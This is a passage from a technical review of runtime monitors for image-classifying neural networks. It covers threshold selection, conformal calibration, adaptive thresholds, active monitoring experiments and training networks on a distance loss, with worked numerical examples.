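When the threshold was chosen using F1, knowing the attack raised the g-mean from 0.730 to 0.787. Choosing the threshold using g-mean instead, without knowing the attack, also raised it to 0.787, and knowing the attack then added only 0.004. Knowing the threat may help more in other cases, because the attacked images here look much like ordinary ones, which made ordinary images unusually good tuning data.

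The last row shows how a mix of threats can lead to a poor threshold. Some threats produce very unusual images that the network still classifies correctly, so some correct predictions get high scores. The threshold with the best g-mean was therefore higher, to avoid rejecting these predictions, and the monitor missed almost 39% of the errors.

Dang and colleagues also compared thresholds chosen by g-mean with those set by the 95% rule. With all four kinds of tuning data, the 95% rule gave higher precision and specificity but lower recall, F1 and g-mean. It can still suit a user whose main concern is false warnings, but 95% is a convention, and often a lenient one for a safety monitor.

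Dang and colleagues also conclude that many studies tune a monitor on one half of the unusual data and test it on the other half, which amounts to knowing the threat in advance. Such tests provide little evidence about how well the monitor would detect threats that nobody anticipated. Dang and colleagues add that engineers who had examples of a threat would normally use them to train the network itself.

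### Automated tuning

Most monitors have settings besides the threshold, such as the number of clusters, and these affect one another. Azeem and colleagues' tool, Monitizer, automates the search for good settings. The user supplies a network and its ordinary data, and can add an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones.

Monitizer can search for settings in three ways. Random search tries a fixed number of arbitrary settings, grid search tries evenly spaced values between a minimum and a maximum, and gradient descent changes the settings step by step in whichever direction improves the result. The tool measures each candidate on validation data and keeps separate test data for the final evaluation. To detect several kinds of unusual input, it repeats the search with different weights for each kind. If there are two objectives,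 it plots the trade-off between them. It can also tune a library of 19 monitors this way and return the best one.

Monitors that meet the same lower limit on accepted ordinary inputs can still accept different shares of them, so their detection rates need to be compared with care. In one of Azeem and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 70%, a monitor with Gaussian intervals accepted about 70% of ordinary digits, while its three competitors accepted more. The Gaussian monitor detected more unusual images, but some of that lead came from its stricter threshold.

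Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a score that ranks inputs in the wrong order. GradNorm, a monitor that uses the network's gradients, had the highest AUROC of all the monitors for digits with added noise, at 89%. For digits with inverted colours its AUROC was 0%, which means that practically every inverted digit was scored as more normal than every ordinary one, and no threshold could have separated them correctly. Azeem and colleagues conclude that users must first decide what they want to detect.

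Monitizer also reports a confidence interval for each measured rate. If the rate is p and the test has n examples, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For the invented monitor at a threshold of 1.5, the false-warning rate is 5% ± 1.4 points and the share of errors caught is 80% ± 7.8 points. The second margin is wider because there are only 100 errors. Engineers usually know a monitor's false-warning rate much more precisely than its rate of missed errors, because correct predictions are more common than errors.

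### Conformal calibration

The 95% rule can go wrong by chance because a limited set of calibration scores only approximates the distribution of future scores. Conformal calibration corrects for this and provides a guarantee. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any score that measures how unusual an input is.

Let n be the number of calibration scores and d the distance score of a new prediction. Its conformal p-value is

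p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least d) / (n + 1).

(Bates and colleagues use scores that are low for unusual inputs, so their formula reverses the inequality.) A small p-value means few calibration scores were as high as the new one. To limit the false-warning rate to α, the monitor warns when p ≤ α.

With 99 calibration scores and a 5% limit on false warnings, the monitor warns when at most four calibration scores are as high as the new one or higher. The threshold is therefore the 95th smallest calibration score, and any new score above it triggers a warning. If the new prediction is of the same kind as those in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The top five places lead to a warning, so the probability of a false warning is exactly 5%, provided there are no ties.

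The conformal rule sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the target limit on the false-warning probability. With 100 scores and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, which keeps the probability below 5%. The plain 95% rule uses the 95th smallest, which gives a probability of 6/101, or 5.9%. The correction is small when n is large.

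The rounding makes the monitor slightly more lenient than it needs to be. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives exact bounds on the false-warning probability for a limit α and n calibration scores. The lower bound is α(n + 1), rounded down and then divided by n + 1, and the upper bound is α. With 50 calibration scores and α = 5%, the probability is between 3.9% and 5%.

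#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This holds when the scores are independent draws from one distribution. It fails when the calibration images were taken in summer and the new image in winter, or when the calibration scores come from the images used to train the network. Scores from training images are probably too low, which would make the threshold too low and cause more false warnings than the guarantee allows.

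The guarantee also covers only false warnings. If the calibration set consists of correct predictions, the monitor will warn about at most 5% of future correct predictions, but it may miss any number of errors. A random score would satisfy the guarantee and catch only about 5% of the errors.

#### Thresholds for each class

A single threshold for all classes limits only the overall rate of warnings on correct predictions. If one of ten equally common classes has naturally large distances, half of its correct predictions could trigger warnings while the other nine classes trigger none, and the overall rate would still be 5%. Calibrating each predicted class separately prevents this, but every class then needs its own calibration scores.

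The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 5% requires at least 19 scores per class and a limit of 1% requires at least 99. At the 5% limit, a monitor with only 18 scores for a class can never warn, because even a prediction with a higher score than all of them gets a p-value of 1/19, or 5.3%. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score, so one odd image determines it. The 43 classes of traffic signs require at least 817 correct predictions at 5% and 4,257 at 1%, spread evenly over the classes.

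#### An unlucky calibration set

The 5% false-warning rate is an average over all the calibration sets that someone might have collected. Bates and colleagues stress that this may not satisfy an engineer who has only one set. With 99 scores, there is about a 44% chance that the chosen threshold's actual false-warning rate is above 5%, and a nearly 10% chance that it is above 8%. With 999 scores, the rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%.

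They therefore construct a stricter p-value. The user chooses a probability in advance, such as 90%, and with that probability the calibration set is one for which the limit holds at every possible threshold. The same method gives an upper bound on the false-warning rate for each threshold, so an engineer can change the threshold afterwards and read off the new bound. The stronger guarantee can make the monitor detect less.

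Sharing one calibration set can also cause extra false alarms when someone combines many p-values, for example to check whether a camera has started to fail. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes that they are independent, but conformal p-values are not, because a calibration set with unusually low scores makes all the new inputs look suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that with three new inputs for every calibration score, a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time when both numbers are large.

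### When errors are rare

Precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the monitor and its threshold stay the same. Let π be the share of predictions that are wrong, r the share of errors that the monitor catches, and f the share of correct predictions that trigger a warning. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The next table is for a monitor that catches 80% of errors. The middle column is based on a false-warning rate of 5%, meaning that the monitor flags 5% of correct predictions. The last column gives the false-warning rate it would need for 90% of its warnings to be justified.

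| Share of predictions that are wrong | Precision | False-warning rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.09% |

A monitor can look excellent in an experiment where half the inputs are novel, even if most of its warnings would be false in ordinary use, where novel inputs are much rarer.

Thresholds set using F1 or expected cost depend on how common errors are, while those set using the 95% rule, conformal calibration or g-mean do not. In the invented example, where an error counts as much as 20 warnings, a threshold of 1.2 had the lowest expected cost with 100 errors per 1,000 predictions. With 10 errors per 1,000, the best threshold would be 2.0, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct predictions that could trigger warnings. Someone who tunes the threshold on a dataset where errors are more common than in actual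 use will set it too low.

Conformal p-values can also limit the share of warnings that are false, if the monitor tests inputs in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m. The monitor then warns about the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the share of warnings that are false is at most α on average.

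The procedure also needs many calibration scores when errors are rare. To warn about k of 1,000 inputs with a limit of 10%, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most k/10,000. With 99 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 1/100, so the procedure warns about either at least 100 inputs or none. To warn about only 10 inputs, it needs at least 999 calibration scores.

### Raising the threshold during operation

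All the rules so far fix the threshold before the monitor starts work. Kueffner and colleagues adjust it during use, when a person provides the true label for each prediction that triggered a warning. If the prediction was correct and the precision of the monitor's warnings has fallen below a target of 90%, the monitor first moves the cluster centres to fit the newly labelled data. It then changes the threshold d* of the predicted class to

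d* + (d − d*) × s*/s.

Here d is the distance score that caused the false warning. The constant s* is 5% of the average number of training images per class, so s* is about 300 for MNIST. The variable s is the number of samples of the class collected so far, though its definition can be read in two ways.

One reading counts every sample of the class in the dataset, including the original training images, while the other counts only the labelled warnings. The table shows the difference for an MNIST class with a threshold of 1 and a false warning at a distance of 1.4.

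| What s counts | s | s*/s | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples, first labelled warning | 6,001 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| Labelled warnings only, first | 1 | 300 | 121 |
| Labelled warnings only, 300th | 300 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Labelled warnings only, 600th | 600 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

If s counts only labelled warnings, an early update would raise the threshold to 121 and practically switch off the monitor for that class. The first reading is much more plausible because it fits both the published algorithm, which adds labelled warnings to the training dataset, and the description of s*/s as a discount that reduces the influence of outliers. Under that reading, each false warning moves the threshold about 5% of the way towards the distance that caused the warning. If every false warning came at a distance of 1.4, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.2 would take about 14 of them.

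Even on this reading, the discount has little effect for newly learned classes. The network learns a new class once people have labelled about s* samples of it, so s starts near 300 and s*/s starts near 1. The first false warning at 1.4 would raise the threshold to almost 1.4.

The update can only raise the threshold. It follows a warning, so d is greater than d*, and s*/s is positive, which means that the added term is always positive. No opposite rule lowers the threshold after a missed error, and the monitor could not apply one, because nobody labels the predictions it accepts. (Moving the centres can still cause the monitor to reject something it used to accept, and a newly learned class starts again at 1.)

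This matters most when errors are rare. A monitor can reach 90% precision if half the inputs are novel, as at the start of Kueffner and colleagues' experiments, but if only 1% of predictions are wrong, the same precision requires a false-warning rate below 0.1%. The monitor would keep missing its target and raising its thresholds. It would catch fewer and fewer errors, and the labels it receives would not show this.

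In the original 2021 conference paper, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger compared a fixed threshold with a moving one on MNIST and found that moving it improved precision. They show this only in a graph, and only for MNIST. Precision is also the measure most likely to improve under a rule that raises the threshold, because fewer doubtful predictions then trigger a warning. The comparison does not show how many more novelties the monitor missed as a result.

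### Checking some of the accepted predictions

To learn about missed errors, someone has to check predictions that the monitor accepted. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' method, a person labels every input that triggers a warning and a random share of the accepted ones, 20% in their experiments. The aim is to keep the share of novel inputs that the monitor misses below a limit, such as 5%, with as few warnings as possible.

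Since people check only one accepted input in five, each novelty they find there stands for five. If they have found 95 novelties among the warnings and one among the accepted inputs, the monitor has probably missed about 5 of 100. The same labels allow an estimate for any other threshold. The method adds a safety margin to each estimate and chooses the highest distance threshold for which the total stays within the limit. (Vishwakarma and colleagues use scores that are high for familiar inputs, so they look for the lowest threshold.)

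The margin shrinks as people find more novelties. At first it is larger than the limit on the missed-novelty rate, so the monitor has to warn about every input. The threshold then rises towards the best value. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that once people have found enough novelties for the proof to apply, the missed-novelty rate stays within the limit at all times, with a probability the user chooses. The proof assumes that the kinds of input do not change.

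The drawback is that people must check every input for a long period. In simulations with a 5% limit, the average length of this period over ten runs was as follows.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Inputs before the monitor accepts anything | Inputs until the missed-novelty rate is within 1 point of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
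| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 354 novelties in every row, so the waiting time is the time it takes to encounter that many. If one input in a thousand were novel, people would have to check about 354,000 inputs before the monitor saved them any work.

Those figures are also optimistic because the experiments used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires. Vishwakarma and colleagues considered the proven margin too pessimistic, so they chose smaller constants by simulating coin tosses. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and a 20% chance of failure, the proven formula would require roughly 17,000 novelties instead of 354. The simulations therefore support the method in practice but lack the full guarantee.

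On CIFAR-10 with a nearest-neighbour score, the method kept the missed-novelty rate within 5%, while a fixed threshold from the 95% rule far exceeded that limit throughout. Without the safety margin, the method also exceeded the limit. When the novelties changed halfway through, from images such as digits and textures to more ordinary photographs, the old labels became misleading. Using only the most recent labels helped the threshold adapt sooner, but having fewer labels widens the safety margin and causes more unnecessary warnings. A more cautious option is to discard all the labels when a change becomes apparent and return to checking everything.

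Limiting missed novelties can make false warnings very common when the score does not separate familiar and novel inputs well, and no choice of threshold can improve that trade-off. If we treat the errors in the invented example as novelties, missing no more than 5% of them would require a threshold of 1.0, which would trigger warnings on 30% of correct predictions.

Yamada and colleagues therefore update the score as well. Once people have labelled enough new novelties, their method trains a new scoring function to separate them from familiar data. The method adopts the new function only if that function accepts clearly more familiar inputs, and then calculates a safe threshold for it. They report that this accepts more familiar inputs than existing methods while keeping missed novelties within the limit. Their proof applies to a stricter version, which estimates the missed-novelty rate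 only from labels collected after training the current score, so that the score isn't tested on the same novelties used to train it. If the novelties change, the missed-novelty rate may exceed the limit until the method has adapted.

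## What does a graded score allow that a verdict does not?

Applying a threshold to a distance score gives a verdict, but the score can't be recovered from that verdict. With a threshold of 1, for example, scores of 1.18 and 6 both become rejections. Someone who has the score and the threshold can therefore do everything that someone with only the verdict can do, and possibly more.

This argument is correct but narrow, because it compares a score only with verdicts derived from it. Another monitor's verdict can contain information that the score lacks. Suppose a class has two training vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and one box encloses both. A new vector at (0.5, 0.5) is in the middle of the box, so its distance is 0. An on/off monitor would warn, because both neurons are on, whereas only one was on at a time in training. No useful threshold on the distance can reproduce that warning, since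 a threshold that rejects a distance of 0 rejects everything.

The contrast also depends on what the designer has the monitor output. Three nested boxes would sort inputs into four levels, which is a coarse score. A monitor that records on/off neuron patterns could report how many neurons differ between the current pattern and the nearest recorded one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan's 2023 paper *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* describes a version that stores the patterns as an array on a graphics processor instead of in a decision diagram, and the array also allows this calculation. Wu and colleagues' "uncertainty" answer is another intermediate option, but it reflects an overlap between boxes for correct and wrong behaviour, not a distance.

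### Uses of the number

A score helps reviewers choose which warnings to check when there are too many to review. In the invented example used earlier to compare thresholds, the network made 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong. At a threshold of 1.0, the monitor gives 365 warnings, 95 of them for wrong predictions. If reviewers have time for only 74 warnings and see only verdicts, they have to pick at random and will find about 19 errors. If they can sort the warnings by score, they can check the 74 with scores above 2.0 and find 65 errors.

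A verdict monitor with a threshold of 2.0 would have produced the same 74 warnings, but its designer would have needed to know in advance how many cases reviewers could check. Reviewers with time for 125 cases would need a different threshold. Sorting, however, requires waiting until the cases have accumulated. A hospital can sort a day's scans in the evening, but a car has to respond to each image as it arrives. Because the unit of distance differs between classes, a ranking across classes may also favour those with small radii.

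The score also makes it easy to change the balance between missed errors and false warnings, called the operating point. In fog, an operator could lower the invented monitor's threshold from 1.5 to 1.2 without changing the stored centres and radii. The monitor would then catch 92 errors instead of 80, but false warnings would rise from 45 to 108. This is only a small advantage over the box monitor, which can also be adjusted by scaling its boxes. The score has a larger advantage for analysing past data, because an engineer with a month of logged scores and true labels can calculate the missed errors and false warnings for any threshold, whereas logged verdicts give those results only for the setting in use at the time.

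A reviewer can use a graded score to see how unusual a case is. The exceedance count of Yahiaoui and colleagues is especially easy to read because it is the number of limits one would have to drop for the closest box to accept the input. A distance may be easier to understand as a rank, such as "further out than 990 of 1,000 correct predictions of this class".

Scores can reveal a problem that builds up gradually. Suppose a camera lens is slowly getting dirty and the typical score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. No single image exceeds the threshold of 1, so a verdict monitor stays silent. A running total can detect the change:

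total = max(0, previous total + score − 0.75).

At the usual score of 0.6, the running total stays near zero. At 0.9, it grows by 0.15 per image and reaches an alarm level of 1.5 after ten images. Counting verdicts would also work if the threshold were 0.75, but that threshold would probably cause many unnecessary warnings about single images.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan treat the time needed to gather evidence as a central difficulty in monitoring perception. Their example is a driving system that processes ten images per second. Waiting for ten images would take one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. Consecutive images are also very similar, so ten high scores may all come from the same harmless oddity.

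Graded monitors can also be combined. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) study systems with neural-network controllers that are proven safe only under certain assumptions. They write the condition for safety as a logical formula, estimate the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the probabilities according to the formula. In two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

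If two independent assumptions hold with probabilities of 90% and 80%, both hold with a probability of 72%. Two monitors that each require 75% and report only accept-or-reject verdicts would both accept, although the combined probability is below 75%. Multiplying the probabilities gives a reliable result only if they are calibrated, so a distance score would first have to be converted into a calibrated probability.

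Finally, a score can guide training. Neural networks learn through many small changes, each meant to reduce a number called the loss. A small change to a feature vector usually changes the distance but not the verdict, so only the distance shows which changes would help.

Yamada and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a scoring function to accept more familiar inputs and fewer novel ones. The number of accepted inputs changes in jumps, so they replaced each yes-or-no answer with

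1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (score − threshold))).

The reliability scores are high for familiar inputs. An input 0.02 above the threshold counts as 0.73 of an acceptance, and one 0.1 above it counts as 0.99. This smooth version of the verdict can only be computed from a score.

### The case for verdicts

The action is often binary, such as whether a car brakes, so someone has to turn the score into a verdict anyway. If the threshold never changes and nobody looks at the number, a score adds nothing. A score is more useful in a system with several possible responses, such as slowing down at 1, switching to another sensor at 1.5 and stopping at 3, although three nested boxes, one for each threshold, would trigger the same responses.

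A score also requires the user to choose a threshold, which is difficult. In the invented example, maximising F1 led to 35 missed errors and maximising g-mean led to 8. A monitor that gives a verdict spares the user this choice, but that helps only if its designer weighed the two kinds of mistake as the user would.

Box monitors are usually easier to audit than distance scores. If the box monitor rejects the toy vector (0.54, 0.48) as a member of A, an auditor can see that neuron 1's value of 0.54 was above its highest value in training, 0.52. The distance score can be equally transparent, but only without PCA. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that monitors from the formal-methods tradition draw the boundary so that all the recorded data count as familiar. A statistical monitor usually excludes some of the data. With a limit of three standard deviations, for instance, about 27 of 10,000 Gaussian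 training values would fall outside.

Another argument for boxes comes from safety proofs. An engineer may want to prove that a network never gives a dangerous output, such as a sharp turn on a straight road. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) simplifies the problem by leaving out the layers before the monitored one. The engineer then only has to prove that the remaining layers give a safe output for every feature vector that could occur. If that set is too large for the proof to succeed, the engineer can use a smaller set built from the training data. The proof then holds only while the feature vector stays inside the smaller set, which a monitor checks during use.

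A proof of this kind needs a sharp boundary. Suppose it covers every vector in A's box. It then covers the corner (0.52, 0.45) even if no training vector was near it, but not (0.54, 0.48), however close that is to the box. The score of 1.18 does not extend the proof to that vector, because the output could become dangerous just outside the box. Raising a distance score's threshold above 1, as Kueffner and colleagues do during operation, accepts vectors the proof does not cover. The proof also establishes only the stated safety property, so the prediction for a vector inside the box can still be wrong.

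A score can also look more precise than it is. The vector (0.54, 0.48) is 1.18 from A's midpoint but 1.27 from its mean. Without the training image at (0.52, 0.48), A's values for neuron 1 would run only from 0.30 to 0.40, and the distance from the midpoint would be 3.8. Removing that one image would therefore make a vector just outside A's range look very unusual, but the monitor would reject the vector in all three cases.

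When the threshold is 1, a change in the score from 0.99 to 1.01 flips the verdict, although the vector has hardly moved. Showing the score lets the reader see that the case was close, provided they don't treat a difference in the second decimal place as meaningful.

### Active monitoring

Kueffner and colleagues tested their quantitative monitor in a process they call active monitoring, in which a network learns new classes during use with help from a person. They trained the network on about half of a dataset's classes and then gave it inputs from all of them. For each input, the process works as follows:

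1. The network predicts a class, and the monitor computes the distance to that class.
2. If the distance exceeds the threshold for the class, the monitor warns and asks a person for the true label. The person also receives the predicted class and the distance.
3. The labelled image is added to the training data.
4. If the network was right, the warning was false, and the monitor adjusts its centres and threshold if its precision is below the target.
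5. If the network was wrong, the process checks whether it is time to retrain the network.

Retraining starts when people have labelled enough images of a new class, such as 300 for MNIST or 50 for CIFAR-10, or when the network's accuracy falls below 95% of its original value. The process keeps the earlier layers, replaces the output layer with a larger one, and trains the resulting network on the old and new images. It then adds the new classes to the monitor. The retrained network is a copy that assists the process and does not replace the original.

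Suppose the network knows only the digits 0 to 4 and labels a 7 as a 1. If the image's feature vector is far from those typical of a 1, the monitor obtains the correct label, 7. After 300 such labels, the network can learn the new class, and later sevens should no longer trigger warnings.

Kueffner and colleagues compared four monitors in this process: the quantitative monitor, the original boxes, a softmax monitor that warns at scores below 0.9, and one that warns at random. All four received the same inputs and followed the same rules for retraining the network. Each could request labels for at most 5% of the dataset, or 10% for EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with 47 classes of handwritten characters.

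The next table gives the average precision of the warnings over five runs.

| Dataset | Quantitative | Boxes | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| EMNIST | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The quantitative monitor was the most precise on four datasets, 10 to 21 percentage points ahead of the boxes. On traffic signs it was less precise than both the boxes and softmax. Kueffner and colleagues call its precision there comparable, though it was 8 points below that of softmax. They explain that once the network has learned most of the signs, a new sign can be quite close to a known one. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the boxes did slightly better, since they also depend on new signs being separated from known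 ones.

The results are less favourable when measured by the number of classes learned. The figures are for the best run and include the classes known at the start.

| Dataset | At start | In total | Quantitative | Boxes | Softmax | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 22 | 43 | 37 | 38 | 34 | 25 |
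| EMNIST | 24 | 47 | 42 | 47 | 47 | 47 |

The quantitative monitor never learned more classes than every other monitor, and on EMNIST it learned five fewer than random warnings did. Random warnings could do so well there because the budget of 11,280 labels, spent at random, gave an average of 240 per class, twice the 120 needed to learn one. On MNIST, 3,000 random labels gave about 300 per class, which is barely enough. Learning all the classes of EMNIST or CIFAR-10 was therefore not demanding, which makes the quantitative monitor's five-class shortfall on EMNIST more noticeable.

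Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor that warns about everything would learn new classes fastest, while one that warns less often may miss novelties and learn more slowly. They prefer a monitor whose warnings are genuine. This is reasonable when the main concern is saving a person's time, but a missed novelty can be more serious in a safety-critical system.

The quantitative monitor requested labels often at first and then less and less, and it made the fewest requests on every dataset except traffic signs. The softmax monitor's requests sometimes became more frequent. Kueffner and colleagues suspect this happened because the retrained network had seen few examples of the new classes and was less confident about them. The precision figures do not show whether a monitor missed more errors as its requests fell, so fewer requests may not be an improvement.

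The networks also did not always learn the new classes well. After active monitoring with the quantitative monitor, test accuracy was 97% on MNIST and 87% on traffic signs, close to the 99% and 88% of networks trained on all classes from the start. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST (79% compared with 91%), EMNIST (71% compared with 86%) and CIFAR-10 (54% compared with 79%). The original CIFAR-10 network was 83% accurate on the five classes it knew, so it would have been right about 42% of the time on all ten. Active monitoring improved on that, but the network still mislabelled nearly half the images.

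### Grading or adaptation?

These experiments do not test the graded score by itself, because only the quantitative monitor adapted after false warnings, while the others changed only when the network learned new classes. Grading alone could not have raised the precision, because with distances measured from the midpoint and a threshold of 1, the quantitative monitor gives the same verdicts as boxes built from the same vectors. Its lead must therefore come from how it used the score or from other differences in how the monitors were built.

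A monitor that only accepts or rejects can still adapt, although Kueffner and colleagues call earlier monitors purely qualitative "and hence not adaptive". A box, for example, can grow to include a vector that caused a false warning. Henzinger and colleagues did something similar when they enlarged their boxes with test images to simulate convergence, and Yahiaoui and colleagues list ease of updating as an advantage of boxes.

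Suppose (0.54, 0.48) caused a false warning for class A. Extending the box would only raise neuron 1's upper limit from 0.52 to 0.54. Raising the threshold to 1.18 would also lower neuron 1's lower limit from 0.30 to 0.28, widen the range for neuron 2, and enlarge any other boxes of the class. Extending the box adds less empty space, but it would need more corrections if the original ranges were too narrow in every direction. A comparison with boxes extended in this way would have shown how much the graded score contributed.

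The MNIST comparison comes closest to testing adaptation separately. A moving threshold gave better precision there than a fixed one, which suggests that adaptation accounted for part of the lead.

Yamada and colleagues more clearly separate the effect of adapting the threshold from that of adapting the score, although all their monitors use scores. On CIFAR-10, adapting the threshold alone kept the share of missed novelties below 5%. When monitoring started from the energy score, adapting the score as well eventually increased the acceptance rate for familiar inputs by over 40%.

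Adapting the score also had drawbacks. The method that adapted both the score and the threshold at first accepted fewer familiar inputs than the one that adapted only the threshold, because it needed more labelled novelties before it could safely accept anything. When the kind of novelty changed, it initially missed more of the new ones because it had specialised in the old ones. A graded score thus allows a monitor to adapt more, but the monitor can then adapt too closely to one kind of novelty.

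Kueffner and colleagues did not test two other uses of the score, choosing which warnings to label and helping a person label them correctly. Each monitor had a limited number of labels, which went to warnings in the order they arose, not to those with the highest scores. The person giving the labels received the distance, but Kueffner and colleagues assume that this person always gives the correct label, so the distance could not improve the person's judgement.

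The share of novel inputs was also unusually high, and the monitors would be much less precise where errors are rare. If we assume that half the predictions were wrong throughout, reducing errors to 1% of predictions would lower the quantitative monitor's precision on MNIST from 81% to about 4% and the boxes' precision from 60% to 1.5%. The share of wrong predictions actually fell as the network learned, so precision at a 1% error rate would probably be somewhat higher, but most warnings would probably still be false. Kueffner and colleagues leave settings with rare novelties to future work.

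The high share of novelties also complicates the comparison between monitors, because a monitor that helps the network learn every class has fewer novelties left to detect. On EMNIST, the box monitor could end up with only ordinary mistakes to detect, while the quantitative monitor always had at least five unknown classes that could produce justified warnings. This may explain part of the quantitative monitor's higher precision.

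### Retraining the network on the distance

The other use Kueffner and colleagues tested is to train the network so that the monitor works better. To catch novelties that fall inside widely spread classes, they retrain the network to pack each class's vectors closer together rather than lower the threshold.

In the toy example, class A has a radius of 0.11 for neuron 1, so a novel vector 0.13 from the centre has a distance of 1.18 (0.13 / 0.11). If retraining halved the spread of A's vectors, the radius would be 0.055 and the distance would rise to 2.36. This works only if retraining does not also move the novel vector towards the centre. Nobody knows in advance what a novelty will look like, so Kueffner and colleagues can train only on the known classes and hope that novelties stay outside.

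They use the distance score itself as a loss. For a training image with the true class y and the feature vector p, the distance loss is

L_d = d(p, y),

the distance from p to the nearest cluster of y. Because the distance depends only on the component with the largest deviation, each training step directly reduces only that deviation. For (0.54, 0.48) and class A, the loss comes from neuron 1. Reducing its value by 0.011 lowers the loss by 0.1, while a small change to neuron 2 has no effect.

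Training on this loss alone would ruin the classifier, since the network could pack the vectors of all classes into one place. Kueffner and colleagues therefore combine it with the ordinary classification loss L_N:

L = αβ × L_d + (1 − α) × L_N.

The factor β brings the two losses to the same scale, because the distance loss tends to be much larger than the classification loss in a network that is already accurate. β is the sum of the classification losses over the training data divided by the sum of the distance losses. If the classification loss averages 0.05 and the distance loss averages 0.5, β is 0.1.

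The weight α determines how much the distance matters. It depends on the network's current accuracy s and a lower bound b that the user chooses:

α = 1 − 10^(−(s − b) / (1 − b)) if s is above b, and α = 0 otherwise.

With a bound of 90% and an accuracy of 95%, the exponent is −0.05 / 0.1 = −0.5, so α = 1 − 10^(−0.5) ≈ 0.68. The distance loss then gets about 68% of the weight and the classification loss about 32%. Other accuracies give the following weights.

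| Network accuracy | α |
|---|---|
| 90% or less | 0 |
| 92% | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.68 |
| 98% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

If the network becomes less accurate, training automatically shifts back towards classification. In one run on traffic signs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 95%, which reduced α. Accuracy recovered after three epochs (passes through the training data), and α rose again to about 0.9. The bound is not guaranteed, because α responds only after accuracy has fallen.

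Changing the network also changes its feature vectors, so the monitor has to be rebuilt after each epoch. This slows training and keeps changing the target the network is trained towards. Kueffner and colleagues therefore stop rebuilding the monitor about halfway through training. In their offline tests, they trained for 16 epochs, using only the classification loss for roughly the first 20% so that the network could form sensible clusters. After the rebuilding stopped, the network kept packing the vectors together until some of the old boxes were empty. The clusters of different classes also moved further apart.

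Kueffner and colleagues then repeated active monitoring with networks trained on the distance loss.

| Dataset | Precision without distance loss | Precision with it | Classes learned without it | Classes learned with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.82 | 10 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.75 | 9 | 9 |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 37 | 42 |

Precision hardly changed, and the one-point differences are no larger than the reported variation between runs. The main improvement was on traffic signs, where the network learned 42 classes instead of 37. Kueffner and colleagues describe this as five more than the second-best approach, but the network learned 38 with the boxes, so the lead was four. The comparison also slightly favors the new method, because the table reports the best run and the new method had seven runs while the others had five.

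The offline tests give clearer evidence because they compare networks trained for the same number of epochs with and without the distance loss. Kueffner and colleagues trained networks on two classes, on half the classes or on all but one, and varied how many unknown classes appeared afterwards. The distance loss improved the monitor's accuracy in almost every case, especially when there were several unknown classes, and left the network's own accuracy about the same. Most of the monitor's improvement came from detecting more novelties.

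On MNIST, the share of correct predictions that triggered false warnings also fell. On the other datasets it sometimes rose, as expected with tighter boxes. In one Fashion-MNIST test, with all but one class known, the false-warning rate rose more than the share of novelties caught did.

The tests do not compare the distance loss with other ways of packing feature vectors together. For example, Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour monitor improved with training that did not use the monitor's own score as the loss. A graded score is therefore one way to obtain tightly packed features, but not necessarily the best. All these methods change the network, so engineers would need permission to use them and would have to repeat any safety tests the original network had passed.

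## When does a distance mislead?

Packing each class's feature vectors into a tighter cluster helps a monitor only if the vectors of novel inputs stay outside the clusters. Some fall inside, so a wrong prediction can get a low distance. A correct prediction can also get a high distance when a change in lighting moves the image's feature vector away from its class.

### Wrong predictions at a short distance

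Li and colleagues trained a small image network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the dogs' feature vectors overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, which is close to guessing.

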